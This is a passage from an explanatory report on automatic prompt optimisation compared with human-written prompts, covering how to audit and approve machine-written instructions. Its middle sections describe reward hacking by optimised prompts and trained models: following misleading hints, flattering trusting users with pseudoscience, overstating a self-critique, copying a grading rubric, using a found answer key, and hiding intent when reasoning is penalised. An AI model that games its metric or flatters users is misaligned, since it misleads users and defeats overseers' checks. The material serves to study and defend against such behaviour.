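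### Twenty hours of expert work

In an older case, the human writer had much more time. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, describes how its lead author, Schulhoff, and DSPy each produced a prompt to detect entrapment in posts to an online support forum. Entrapment, the feeling that there is no way out of an unbearable situation, is an important predictor of a suicidal crisis. Two trained coders had labelled 221 posts. Schulhoff developed his prompts on 121 of them and kept 100 for testing.

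He spent about 20 hours on the task, over 47 recorded steps. At first the model gave mental health advice instead of a label, so he switched to another version of GPT-4. His best prompt contained a description of entrapment, ten worked examples with reasoning, and an email about the aims of the project. It reached an F1 of 0.53 on the development posts. F1 here combines the share of flagged posts that show entrapment (0.38) with the share of entrapment posts that were flagged (0.86).

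DSPy started from the same description and spent 16 iterations choosing demonstrations. Schulhoff and his co-authors tested one of its prompts unchanged and another after editing it slightly by hand. The better of the two scored 0.548 on the test posts, far higher than any of Schulhoff's own prompts. The researchers conclude that combining automation with human revision worked best, so the revised prompt probably scored the 0.548.

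The published precision and recall imply that the prompt flagged 52 of the 100 posts, 20 of them correctly, and missed one true case. Flagging every post would have given an F1 score of 0.35, so the prompt was useful, but it raised 32 false alarms. With only 21 true cases, a few posts could change the result a lot. DSPy also ran on a different version of GPT-4 from the one Schulhoff had switched to, which may explain part of its lead. "The Prompt Report" presents the case as an illustration of how an expert works, not as an experiment.

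Much of the expert's work resembled an optimiser's. Schulhoff tried variants and kept whichever scored best on the same posts, which exposed him to the same selection noise. He also accidentally pasted the email in twice. Removing the duplicate lowered F1 from 0.53 to 0.45, and so did replacing the names in the email with random ones. Nobody could explain either effect, though rerunning an identical prompt could change the score by as much as 0.04.

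Schulhoff also introduced an error that DSPy's prompt didn't have. To reduce false alarms, he told the model to count only explicit statements of feeling trapped. But clinical experts who had read the posts found that people often express entrapment indirectly, and missing someone at risk is probably worse than a false alarm. Schulhoff had worked from a brief summary and the labels, without regular contact with those experts. DSPy, however, would have kept the same rule if it had raised the F1 score, which weights false alarms and missed cases equally.

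### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects now include a file of instructions for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Some developers write this file themselves, and others have an agent generate it with a built-in command. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, compared the two on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects. Each agent had one attempt per task, and a solution counted as a success if it passed all the tests:

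| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 30B Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Average cost per task | $0.46 | $0.56 | $0.55 |

The developers' files scored about four points higher than the generated ones (the paper's figure of 7% is the relative difference). The gap is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.038) but would not be after a standard correction for the four comparisons the researchers made. Neither kind of file was significantly better or worse than having none, and both raised costs by about a fifth.

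When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation from the projects, the generated files became better than the developers' files. This suggests that the developers' advantage comes from adding information that nobody had written down, while generated files mostly repeat what agents could read elsewhere in the project. The agents did act on what they read. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

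These generated files don't represent optimised prompts well, because the agent wrote each one in a single pass and nobody scored alternatives. The measure of success is also narrow. Developers often use files like these to set conventions on style or error handling. Following those conventions takes the agent extra work, which doesn't count towards success in the table if the tests don't check them.

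Other researchers disagree about how these files affect an agent's output and running time. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that having an AGENTS.md file cut average output by 20% and average time per task from 163 to 130 seconds. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports no detectable gain in correctness on three projects, though the study could have missed a gain of about 10 points. Neither result shows whether human-written files work better than generated ones.

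### One draft or several tested ones

The gap between people and models is much wider for agents' skill files. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested agents on 87 tasks in eight fields, with skills that contributors had taken from public collections or based on their own expertise. They also had three agents write their own skills before starting work:

| Agent | No skill | Agent's own skill | Human-curated skill |
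|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse when they wrote their own skills than when they wrote none. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents never opening the skills they had written, writing taking effort away from the task, and some skills containing errors stated as fact. The study probably overstates the benefit of the curated skills, because the researchers dropped candidate tasks on which results did not differ measurably between conditions.

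The results are different when the drafts are tested. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 83 tasks from the same benchmark with GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model. Its optimiser is an agent that runs practice tasks, reads the failures and writes up to four versions of a skill. A separate reviewing agent can reject any of them.

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Agent's own, untested | 42.9% |
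| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Optimised | 60.7% |

Using the untested skills again gave slightly worse results than using none, so a model's first draft is weak evidence of what an optimiser can produce. Optimising one skill took 8.7 million input tokens on average and needed a program that could score the practice runs.

However, the comparison with people is uneven because the optimiser wrote a separate skill for each task after practising with feedback, while the human-curated skills had to cover a class of problems and came from people who weren't writing for the benchmark. Most of the optimiser's lead also comes from five maths tasks, where its skills had a 92% success rate, against 40% for the human-curated ones. The lead is 4.3 points across all tasks, but about 1.3 points without those five.

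### What people and optimisers each contributed

These results could mean that people supply facts and aims that the data lack, while optimisers find wording and formats that people don't try. The evidence is fairly good for facts and formats but weak for aims.

The deleted documentation supports the point about facts, and so do the results that Tao and colleagues give for each field:

| Field | Tasks | Human-curated | Optimised |
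|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| Natural science | 14 | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Industrial systems | 11 | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| Office work | 14 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Media production | 9 | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Software engineering | 14 | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Mathematics | 5 | 40.0% | 92.0% |

Human-written skills did better in three fields where success plausibly depends on specialist knowledge that a failed practice run doesn't reveal. In software and maths, models already have a lot of knowledge, and an agent can often use a failure to correct its approach. With so few tasks per field, this pattern is only plausible. The optimiser also succeeded in 30.5% of attempts at 19 tasks that agents had failed both without a skill and with the human-curated one, so it did more than reproduce what people already knew.

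The scores are less informative about aims. Removing the project email lowered Schulhoff's F1 from 0.53 to 0.39, which suggests that background on the purpose helped his prompt, although DSPy then scored higher without the email. No score reflects an aim that the metric leaves out, such as a strong preference for not missing anyone at risk, so these comparisons probably undervalue the aims people contribute.

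GEPA's maths prompts are the clearest case of an optimiser finding a better format. If format is a large part of what optimisers add, they should add little when a person has already settled it. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) is a rough test of this, because its hand-written prompts already prescribed the form of the answer, such as only "True" or "False". With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, these prompts averaged 74.5% on six datasets. After an optimiser revised them in response to errors, they averaged between 74.0% and 74.3%, depending on how many examples the optimiser had. The hand-written prompts scored up to 78.3% when the five most similar worked examples were added to each question. The optimiser had only three rounds, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the revisions itself, so a stronger reflection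 model might have improved the prompts more.

Few studies compare human-written instructions with those from an optimiser that tests its drafts. Four that do are *The Prompt Report*, by Schulhoff and his co-authors, and separate studies by Giummarra, Krazius and Tao, each with colleagues. None had several people write instructions for the same task, so the results may reflect what one writer happened to do rather than what people can do in general. Nor did any give the person and the optimiser the same feedback and the same amount of time. Schulhoff had 20 hours and a set of labelled posts to work with, while the 50-word prompts in the Giummarra study may have taken a few minutes to write.

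Differences between individual writers could easily matter more than the difference between people and machines. In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2025) wrote several versions of each part of a prompt for finding psychological concepts, such as negative core beliefs, in people's writing. Software combined the parts at random and kept the combination whose results agreed best with human coders on training data. On the concepts that take most interpretation, agreement was up to 65% higher with the best prompt than with an ineffective one. An optimiser could therefore look very good or useless depending on which of those prompts it was compared with. Their method also lets a team choose prompts by score while people write every sentence the model reads.

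## Reading the optimised prompt for unwanted behaviour

A team can read the instructions an optimiser writes before using them. This matters because an optimiser keeps whatever raises the score, including reward hacking, which is scoring well on the metric in ways its designer didn't intend. In the invented refund example, prompt B won by promising refunds that the company's policy doesn't allow. If B contained a line such as "offer a full refund whenever the customer sounds upset", a reviewer could find and delete it.

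### Why text is easier to inspect than weights

Any change that a prompt optimiser makes to a system's behaviour has to come from the text, because the weights $\Theta$ stay the same. If $\Pi_0$ is the seed prompt, $\Pi^{*}$ the optimised one and $\Theta'$ the weights after reinforcement learning, prompt optimisation and reinforcement learning respectively turn the original system $\Phi(x;\,\Pi_0,\Theta)$ into

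$$\Phi(x;\,\Pi^{*},\Theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Phi(x;\,\Pi_0,\Theta')$$

A reviewer can compare $\Pi_0$ with $\Pi^{*}$ and read what changed, but the difference between $\Theta$ and $\Theta'$ is a very long list of numbers from which nobody can directly read a strategy.

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (revised June 2026), Biddulph and Carroll propose running a prompt optimiser on a reward function, reading the resulting prompt to find out in plain English what the function encourages, and then deleting the unwanted instructions.

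The usual way to catch reward hacking in a trained model is to monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Biddulph and Carroll point out several weaknesses in this method. Some models answer without written reasoning, or reason in text that people can't follow. A model can make a quick choice, such as whether to agree with someone, without writing anything about it. Monitoring covers only tasks that have already come up, so a strategy for rare inputs can stay hidden for a long time. Finding a hack in the reasoning also doesn't provide a way to remove it. A system prompt, by contrast, is a single document that applies to every task, and anyone on the team can edit it.

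A reviewer can read the optimised prompt $\Pi^{*}$, but the system's behaviour also depends on the model's weights $\Theta$, which remain unreadable. Reading the prompt therefore helps only if the model reacts to the words roughly as a person would expect.

### Three reward functions with known flaws

Biddulph and Carroll tested the idea in three environments (sets of tasks with a reward function), each with a deliberate flaw. They optimised prompts with GEPA and separately trained models with reinforcement learning.

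| Environment | Task | What earns a high reward | What a designer would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | Multiple-choice questions, half of them with a hint that points to a wrong answer | Following the hint if there is one, and otherwise answering correctly | The correct answer every time |
| Targeted flattery | Replying to simulated users who have false or speculative ideas | Agreeing with users who trust AI and correcting those who don't | An honest reply to everyone |
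| Word chains | Linking words through common phrases, then criticising the result | A self-critique that convinces the grader that every link is sound | Good links and an honest critique |

In the flattery environment, the model receives "memories" of a user's past conversations. Some users followed AI advice without question, while others checked it with a doctor or a lawyer. The setup imitates how training on users' ratings can reward a model for telling people what they want to hear.

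In the third environment, a valid chain might be ROCK, ROLL, DICE, from "rock and roll" and "roll the dice". The language model that grades the chain also reads the self-critique and can give a lower score if the critique mentions a weak link, so the reward encourages overconfidence.

Biddulph and Carroll chose these three hacks because they require no planning, so they expected trained models to use them without mentioning it. Hacks in coding tasks usually take several steps, and the model's reasoning tends to reveal them, so the advantage of prompts would probably be smaller there.

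### How often the prompts described the hack

There is little hacking to detect in a model that seldom hacks, so the researchers compared prompted and trained models across a range of hacking rates. They checked whether GEPA's optimised prompts described the hacking strategy and whether models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it in their reasoning. In all three environments, the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the strategy in what the researchers call "a significant majority of cases". Trained models that hacked at similar rates mentioned it less consistently.

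The first step in one especially blunt flattery prompt is to "Determine the Reality" from the user's history. If the user consults professionals or checks facts, the model should debunk the user's suspicion as stress or a cognitive error. If the user acts on advice "without review", the model should confirm the suspicion and cite things like covert surveillance or quantum mechanics. The prompt includes sample replies to someone who believes that their tiles are tracking them. The reply to a sceptical user suggests seeing a mental health professional, while the reply to a trusting user says that industrial surveillance is a documented reality and that signal-blocking pouches may help.

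A reader needs no technical training to see what is wrong with that prompt. The models trained on the same reward only sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's idea, and very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

The result supports the basic argument, but it is less surprising than it may seem. If the target model doesn't already flatter trusting users, something in the prompt has to make it do so, whereas training can change a model's behaviour without putting the strategy in writing. A minority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking also didn't describe it. And the researchers knew what to look for because they had built the hacks themselves, while a reviewer of an ordinary business prompt doesn't know which hack to expect, or whether there is one.

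Length makes the reviewer's job harder. The main rule in the flattery prompt was hard to spot among others about bold type, headings and tone. Biddulph and Carroll wrote a procedure that automatically removes text that doesn't contribute to the reward. It leaves mostly the rule for sorting users and the two opposite ways of replying, so the hack is easy to see. Other optimisers can produce text that is even more tiring to read. According to *PREFPO*, which introduces an optimiser based on pairwise comparisons, TextGrad's prompts grew to as much as 14.7 times their starting length, and 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive. The figures for the paper's own optimiser were 4.7 times and 1.4%.

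### Deleting the hack

In the next step, which Biddulph and Carroll call prompt sanitisation, a language model removes the passages that describe the hack and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The researchers then measured the proxy reward, the flawed score that GEPA had maximised, and the true reward, which measures what a designer would want. In general, the proxy reward fell after sanitisation, the true reward rose and the model hacked less often.

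The prompts evidently contained useful advice as well as hacks, such as how to find the best answer or structure a reply, and deleting the hacks left this advice intact. This is an advantage over a trained model, in which nobody can isolate the weights that encode a hack and delete only those.

But successfully deleting a hack from the prompt lowers the score, so a team that accepts a prompt only if it beats the previous one on the metric would reject the sanitised version. Biddulph and Carroll could see that the deletion had helped because they had a second measure without the metric's flaw. Most teams don't have one, since they would have used it as the metric in the first place. They have to rely on partial substitutes, such as reading a sample of replies or counting one kind of violation.

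Even the true reward can miss unwanted behaviour. When the researchers sanitised the shortened flattery prompt, as an illustration, only two pieces of advice remained: to reply that there is no scientific evidence and cite psychology, stress or fatigue, and to make recommendations that "sound professional", such as seeking therapy. That prompt no longer flatters anyone, but a real user who correctly suspects that an app is recording their location might also be told to seek therapy. The tests probably couldn't detect this problem, because all the simulated users had false or speculative ideas, so constant disagreement didn't lower the reward.

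In a few cases, the sanitising model deleted the main description of a hack but left other wording that still caused some hacking, though less than the full prompt had. Some multiple-choice questions included a hint in the form of a fake Python script that seemed to mark a particular answer as correct. The leftover sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the target model copy the script's answer more often. In the flattery environment, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model confirm users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Sample replies can also cause hacking because they demonstrate a hack without describing it.

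Biddulph and Carroll reply that a person could probably catch such phrases by looking for anything odd, and that careful reading is practical because each run produces only one prompt. That seems right for the grading script. The list of jargon is harder to catch, because a similar list would look normal in a prompt for a medical or security product.

They also mention unreadable prompts, such as the random-looking strings that some older methods find with gradients to change a model's behaviour. GEPA never produced any in their experiments, and they don't expect it to unless someone trains the reflection model to write that way.

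### Behaviour that never reaches the prompt

An optimised prompt needs instructions only for things the target model wouldn't do anyway. In an early version of the word-chain task, the request asked the model to explain "with a ruthlessly critical eye" how strong each link was. Even before optimisation, the model often left out any criticism that could lower its score, so the prompt didn't need to tell it to. Biddulph and Carroll fixed this by asking the model to list as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. They warn that anyone who wants to know what a reward function encourages may have to start with a model that doesn't already hack the reward.

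A clean prompt therefore doesn't prove that the system behaves well. If the refund assistant's model already promises refunds too freely, the optimised prompt may not mention refunds, and a reviewer will find nothing to delete. The reviewer has to read the assistant's replies to find the problem, which will also appear with the seed prompt.

Evidence of a hack can also appear in the record of a run rather than in the prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of systems that improve themselves using a model judge, describes an agent that found the expected answers in its working environment and used them. A reviewer who read only the prompt could easily miss this, but the agent's recorded reasoning openly referred to the answer key.

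Optimised prompts also failed to match the reward from reinforcement learning in two of the three environments. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words, and that GEPA makes a few large changes where training makes many small ones. They expect better results from training the reflection model for the job, or from optimising the code around the target model as well as its prompt.

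In another experiment, GEPA received examples of work by a teacher, a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same task. GEPA used them to write better prompts, which closed part of the gap. The examples helped even when they left out the teacher's reasoning, so the method might work with a teacher that writes no reasoning or whose reasoning is unreadable.

With a teacher, the method can also describe in words what a trained model has learned. But the description covers only what the reflection model detected and put into words. A prompt can also reproduce the teacher's results using a different strategy, and it would then give the wrong explanation of how the teacher works. A strategy's absence from the prompt is weak evidence that the trained model doesn't use it, especially where the prompt earned less reward.

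The gap matters less to a team that only plans to use the optimised prompt, because its reviewers are reading the text the model will follow, however well another method might have scored.

The prompts can also help a team repair the reward function. If a prompt tells the model to follow hints, the team should remove the hints from the training data. In the word-chain task, the team can cut out the self-critique before the chain is graded. These repairs are often better than deleting the passage from the prompt, because otherwise the next optimisation run would still reward the hack and could produce it again.

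### A grading rubric copied into a prompt

Yang and Li found a milder flaw in an experiment that wasn't designed to produce one, unlike Biddulph and Carroll, who planted theirs. They used GEPA to optimise a financial analysis prompt for GPT-6, and the optimised prompt contained a section of style rules. The model had to write summaries in a format with two templates and list metrics under specified names. The section also included a warning that violations would score zero.

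The templates and names came from the scoring code. GEPA's feedback included a separate result for each scoring dimension, and from the failures the reflection model worked out much of the rubric. Yang and Li then deleted the section and scored the prompt again:

| Prompt | Overall score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.704 | 0.41 |
| GEPA's prompt | 0.844 | 0.687 |
| GEPA's prompt without the style rules | 0.809 | 0.617 |

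About a quarter of the total gain disappeared (0.035 of 0.14). Yang and Li attribute the other 0.105 to better instructions, such as a clearer order of calculation and clearer accounting terms.

These numbers are only a rough guide because they come from one prompt on one task, and the paper's standard test set has 20 examples. On a set that size, a change of 0.035 in the average equals 0.7 of the marks for a single example. GEPA's score in the table also differs from the 0.8914 given in one passage, and the paper doesn't explain why, although the reported gain of 0.14 fits the table.

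A deletion test also can't establish that a passage is a hack, because a legitimate instruction can contribute just as much to the score. If the company's other software needs those exact names to find the figures, the naming rule is a real requirement that the seed prompt had left out. The warning about scoring zero has no such purpose, because nobody scores the answers once the model is in use. Someone who knows what the output is for has to judge whether each line is a real requirement. The remaining 0.105 may not be entirely genuine either. It is what was left after deleting the one passage that Yang and Li had identified, and other lines may exploit the scoring code less obviously.

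A case in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* is easier to classify. One judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords when grading explanations. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those words. The preamble scored very well and broke no rule, but it was meaningless.

Rewrites like these may be common. In *PREFPO*, a model judge flagged 85.8% of TextGrad's prompts for gaming the evaluation criteria, compared with 37.2% for the paper's own optimiser. These rates depend on how the judge distinguishes stating a requirement from exploiting it, which was also the difficulty in the financial case. A team that screens prompts with a model judge should check the judge's verdicts against people's, using prompts that it didn't use to tune the screening. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, researchers tuned a judge until it agreed with 80%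 of human labels on a small subset of software projects, but agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

A hack in a prompt can do more damage than a hack in a single answer because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, the system reuses the prompt on every future input. For the same reason, a reviewer can remove the hack for all future inputs by editing the prompt once.

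### Harmless-looking text with large effects

The passages discussed so far are hard to recognise, but a careful reader could in principle understand them. Agrawal and colleagues showed that a prompt can also have an effect that hardly any reader would predict. They reversed the score in GEPA so that the optimiser searched for prompts that made the target model fail. The prompts still had to contain everything needed for the task and couldn't contradict it.

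They ran this search on competition maths problems from 2022 to 2024 and tested the result on the 30 problems of AIME-2025, with GPT-5 Mini attempting each one five times. The winning prompt, in the abridged form they published, kept the task and the required answer format but added that honey never spoils, the Nile is the longest river in the world, and dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% (114 of 150 attempts) to 10% (15 of 150).

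Most of the responses ended with the placeholder from the format instruction, the words "final answer" in angle brackets, instead of the number, so the model could probably still do the maths. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the problem to the combination of irrelevant details and a strict format rule, since the same format hadn't caused it in the original prompt.

The trivia may not be the whole explanation, because the two prompts also word the format rule differently. Under the original, the answer must be "in exactly the format" shown, while under the new one it must be formatted "exactly as" the placeholder, which is easier to take literally. Testing the new sentence without the trivia, and the trivia with the old sentence, would separate the two possible causes.

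Either way, a reviewer would have expected the prompt to be a bit silly but otherwise fine. An ordinary optimiser wouldn't keep it, because it scores so badly. The experiment shows that such effects are possible, but not that they are common in prompts optimised for a high score. The greater danger is probably text that affects something the metric doesn't measure. If nobody scored politeness, an optimiser could keep a sentence that made the refund assistant ruder but left its accuracy unchanged.

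Limits on editing don't solve this problem. In reinforcement learning, developers can directly limit changes in a model's behaviour by adding a KL penalty for moving its output probabilities too far from those of the original model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that a limit on prompt edits, like the one in SkillOpt, has no such direct effect. It limits how many words change, and a few sentences of trivia were enough to ruin most of the answers in Agrawal and colleagues' test.

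### Why a prompt's appearance shouldn't be part of its score

If hacks are often readable, a team might want to automate the reading. A model judge could check each candidate prompt and deduct points for anything suspicious, so that the optimiser learns to avoid hacks during the search.

Evidence from model training suggests this could backfire. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes research in which developers penalised models for the content of their reasoning. Light pressure could improve performance, but aggressive penalties taught models to hide their intent behind harmless-looking text.

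That research studied the reasoning of models in training, so applying the lesson to optimised prompts is an inference. The mechanism seems likely to carry over, because it requires only a search that keeps whatever scores well. Suppose one candidate prompt tells the model to agree with trusting users, and another tells it to "meet each user within their own view of the world". If both produce the same flattery but only the first is penalised for its wording, the optimiser will keep the second. Phrases left in Biddulph and Carroll's sanitised prompts show that such wording exists, though there it was weaker than the full description.

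Penalising the behaviour itself doesn't carry the same risk. A metric that gives zero to any reply that breaks the refund policy reduces the reward for improper promises, however the prompt is worded. The prompt's text is more useful as independent evidence for people to read after the search has finished. Rerunning the optimiser until a prompt passes the review would gradually make that evidence less reliable too, because it also selects for innocent-looking text. When a review finds a hack, it is better to correct the metric before running the optimiser again.

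### An audit procedure

These studies suggest a way to examine an optimised prompt that combines reading with tests. It needs a set of tasks that the optimiser hasn't used:

1. Read the optimised prompt next to the seed prompt and the metric. Mark any mention of scores or graders, any rule that treats some users differently, all sample replies, and any text with no obvious purpose.
2. Run both prompts on the audit tasks. Record the score and also the behaviour that the metric leaves out, such as promises outside the refund policy.
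3. Delete one passage at a time and run the rest of the prompt on the same tasks.
4. Delete all the suspicious passages together and run it again.
5. Write extra tasks that would bring out the behaviour the reviewer is worried about, and read the replies.
6. Make the final edits and test the edited prompt on fresh tasks.

The fourth step is there because two passages can do the same job. Here are invented results for the refund assistant's prompt B, scored with the original metric:

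| Version of prompt B | Score | Replies outside policy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.87 | 12% |
| Without "Check the order record first" | 0.79 | 13% |
| Without "If the customer is upset, offer whatever will settle the matter" | 0.86 | 11% |
| Without "Never close a request until the customer is satisfied" | 0.86 | 10% |
| Without the last two | 0.80 | 2% |

Deleting either of the two suspicious sentences changes almost nothing, because the other still pushes the model towards improper refunds. The violation rate falls only when both are deleted. The score also falls, but the team should accept that here, since much of the loss presumably comes from refusing refunds that customers weren't entitled to. Testing every pair of passages would soon become impractical (12 passages make 66 pairs), so it makes sense to test the suspicious passages as a group.

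Small differences in such a table mean little. If a deletion changes the result on a tenth of 200 pass-or-fail tasks, the typical error in the measured difference is 2.2 points. With 12 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 46% chance that at least one harmless deletion will look significant. Running the complete prompt and 12 shortened versions on 200 tasks takes 2,600 rollouts, nearly as many as the small MIPROv2 search described earlier. A team with less money can limit the tests to the passages it marked while reading. It should still test those passages even if similar phrases did no harm elsewhere, because Gong and Wen found that the same kind of edit was associated with different results on different groups of tasks.

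An average score is not enough to detect rare behaviour. If 200 replies contain no improper promises, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 15,000 improper promises in a million requests. This uses the standard approximation that the upper limit is $3/n$ when $n$ trials produce no cases. The extra tasks in step 5 help because they focus on situations where the behaviour is likely. For the refund assistant, these might include an angry customer writing 45 days after delivery, or the same request from one customer who questions everything and another who accepts whatever the assistant writes.

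The reviewer should also run those tasks with the seed prompt. If the violation rate is just as high, the behaviour probably comes from the model or the seed prompt, and deleting what the optimiser added won't remove it.

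## Approving and maintaining machine-written instructions in use

An audit can find a bad line in an optimised prompt, but someone still has to decide whether to use the prompt, and decide again whenever the company's policy, its customers or the model changes. Several companies now sell optimisers with a built-in approval step, and their documentation describes what they expect a person to check.

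### Microsoft Foundry's agent optimiser

Microsoft Foundry is a platform for building and running agents. Its optimiser, mentioned earlier, can change instructions, skills, tool descriptions and the choice of model. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026), it uses production traces, expert annotations and evaluations to propose and rank changes. Two posts from November, Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* (2026) and a guide to scheduled runs by Microsoft (2026), describe a cycle that goes roughly like this:

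1. Foundry records traces of the agent's live work. A feature called agent insights searches them for recurring problems, such as changing an order before checking that the customer is eligible.
2. A developer reads the findings and the linked conversations, and picks the problems to work on.
3. Foundry turns traces into test tasks. In the scheduled version, people review the labels that give the right outcome for each task.
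4. The optimiser runs the current agent on the tasks. If an old failure doesn't recur, no candidate gets credit for fixing it.
5. The optimiser proposes changes based on the failures, then scores the candidates.
6. A developer compares the scores and the old and new text, then promotes a candidate or keeps the current agent.
7. The promoted candidate becomes a new version, and the team can return to the old one.

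People approve the choice of problems, the labels and the final candidate prompt. When the process runs on a schedule, an engineer reviews the change before release, and the candidate must also pass regression tests on held-out tasks.

These approvals don't cover the search. To score a candidate, Foundry lets the agent use its tools, so a test run can change a live database even if nobody promotes the candidate. The refund assistant could pay real refunds while the optimiser was comparing prompts. Microsoft therefore recommends read-only access or separate test resources.

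Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* describes an agent that approves business travel. The agent let through a $4,800 trip without a vice-president's approval because it never called the budget tool. A hand-written rule about cost fixed that case, but the agent then began escalating every emergency trip. The optimiser's prompt added a cost threshold and an escalation procedure, and the agent sent the trip for review because it cost more than $3,000. The old instructions had no explicit threshold, so whoever approves the new prompt should check that $3,000 is the company's actual limit.

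Microsoft's engineers say they kept human approval because some proposed fixes passed the tests but caused failures on inputs the tests didn't cover. Adding test tasks would probably catch more of these failures than reading the prompt more carefully.

The approver may also be relying on a metric that no person wrote. Foundry can generate both the tasks and the scoring criteria from the agent's existing instructions. In an example from Microsoft's *Introducing Agent Optimizer in Foundry Agent Service* (2026), it produced 15 tasks and six weighted criteria. Policy compliance had a weight of 10 and safety boundaries 3, out of a total of 33. If the final score is a weighted average, a candidate whose safety score fell from 1 to 0 could keep the same final score by raising policy compliance from 0.6 to 0.9. The guide to scheduled runs avoids this by requiring candidates to pass every critical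 safety and business check.

The same launch post shows a score rising from 0.60 to 0.92. The optimiser used one set of tasks both to guide the changes and to rank the candidates, so 0.92 is probably higher than the chosen instructions would score on new tasks.

Foundry keeps a fuller record when it learns skills from traces. *Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a retail agent that promised a full $33 refund on a cancelled order, although its system prompt specified a $5 fee. The skill optimiser writes lessons from such traces. Each lesson has to include a quotation from the trace, and the software drops any quotation it can't find there. It records the reason for each change and the traces behind it, and saves the skill as a version that nobody can edit. A developer has to attach the skill to the agent. On Microsoft's internal benchmarks,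 learned skills added 9.2 points on average. When the software had to generate its own scoring rubric, the rubric pointed in the right direction in 31 of 35 runs and could have misled an approver in the other four.

In November 2026, agent insights was generally available, but the optimiser was still in preview. Microsoft provides the preview without a service-level agreement (a commitment on matters such as uptime) and doesn't recommend it for production workloads, although its guides are about improving agents in production.

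### Amazon's version

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a similar service for agents, called AgentCore. The customer supplies traces and chooses an evaluator, and the service returns a new system prompt or new tool descriptions. AWS's *How it works* says each recommendation comes with an explanation of what changed and why. While the service was in preview, AWS promised in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore launches capabilities for optimizing agent performance in preview* (2026) that no recommendation would ship without the customer's approval.

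Amazon's product was further along than Microsoft's. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents* (2026), recommendations, batch tests and A/B tests became generally available on 17 June, while insights remained in preview. An A/B test sends some live traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one, then compares the results.

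An A/B test can reveal failures that a fixed test set misses, but those failures affect real customers. If the refund company sent 10,000 requests to prompt B, which breaks policy in 12% of its replies, the test would produce about 1,200 improper promises, compared with 100 for prompt A. Someone should therefore approve the prompt before the test starts and set a violation rate at which the test stops.

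AWS also stores configurations as fixed versions, but calls to its preview features didn't appear in CloudTrail, Amazon's audit log. AWS's *AgentCore optimization* warns of this and tells customers not to use the features for work that requires an audit log. AWS said CloudTrail support would follow shortly, so a company that needs an audit trail should check that it is now available.

### Freezing the prompt or improving it continually

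The simplest arrangement is to optimise once and freeze the result. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (2026) recommends fixing the version, testing exactly that version, approving it and then observing the outcomes, an order that suits this arrangement well. One audit covers the text for as long as it stays in use. But a frozen prompt can go out of date. If the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, the model will promise refunds the company no longer offers until someone changes the old rule. An approved prompt can also fail with a new model, so the team has to retest it even when nobody has edited it.

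Teams can also let the optimiser keep proposing changes and have a person approve each one, as Microsoft and Amazon do. The prompt can then follow changes in what customers ask for, but small losses can accumulate. If the team accepts a drop of up to one point in a category at each release, 12 monthly releases could lower that category by 12 points without breaking the rule. In Microsoft's scheduled cycle, each promoted version becomes the baseline for the next comparison, so the fixed quality floor that Microsoft also requires is important.

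Mistakes in approval accumulate too. Suppose each approved change has an independent 2% chance of containing a serious fault that the approver missed. The chance of at least one such fault in a year is

$$1 - 0.98^{12} \approx 22\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1 - 0.98^{52} \approx 65\%$$

for monthly and weekly releases respectively. The regression tests also become less reliable as a measure of progress if the team reuses them for every release.

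A score can fall for reasons that don't call for a new prompt, so Microsoft advises teams to check first for a tool outage, a surge in a new kind of request or a change to the grader. If an optimiser rewrote the instructions in response to any of these, the agent could easily perform worse once conditions returned to normal.

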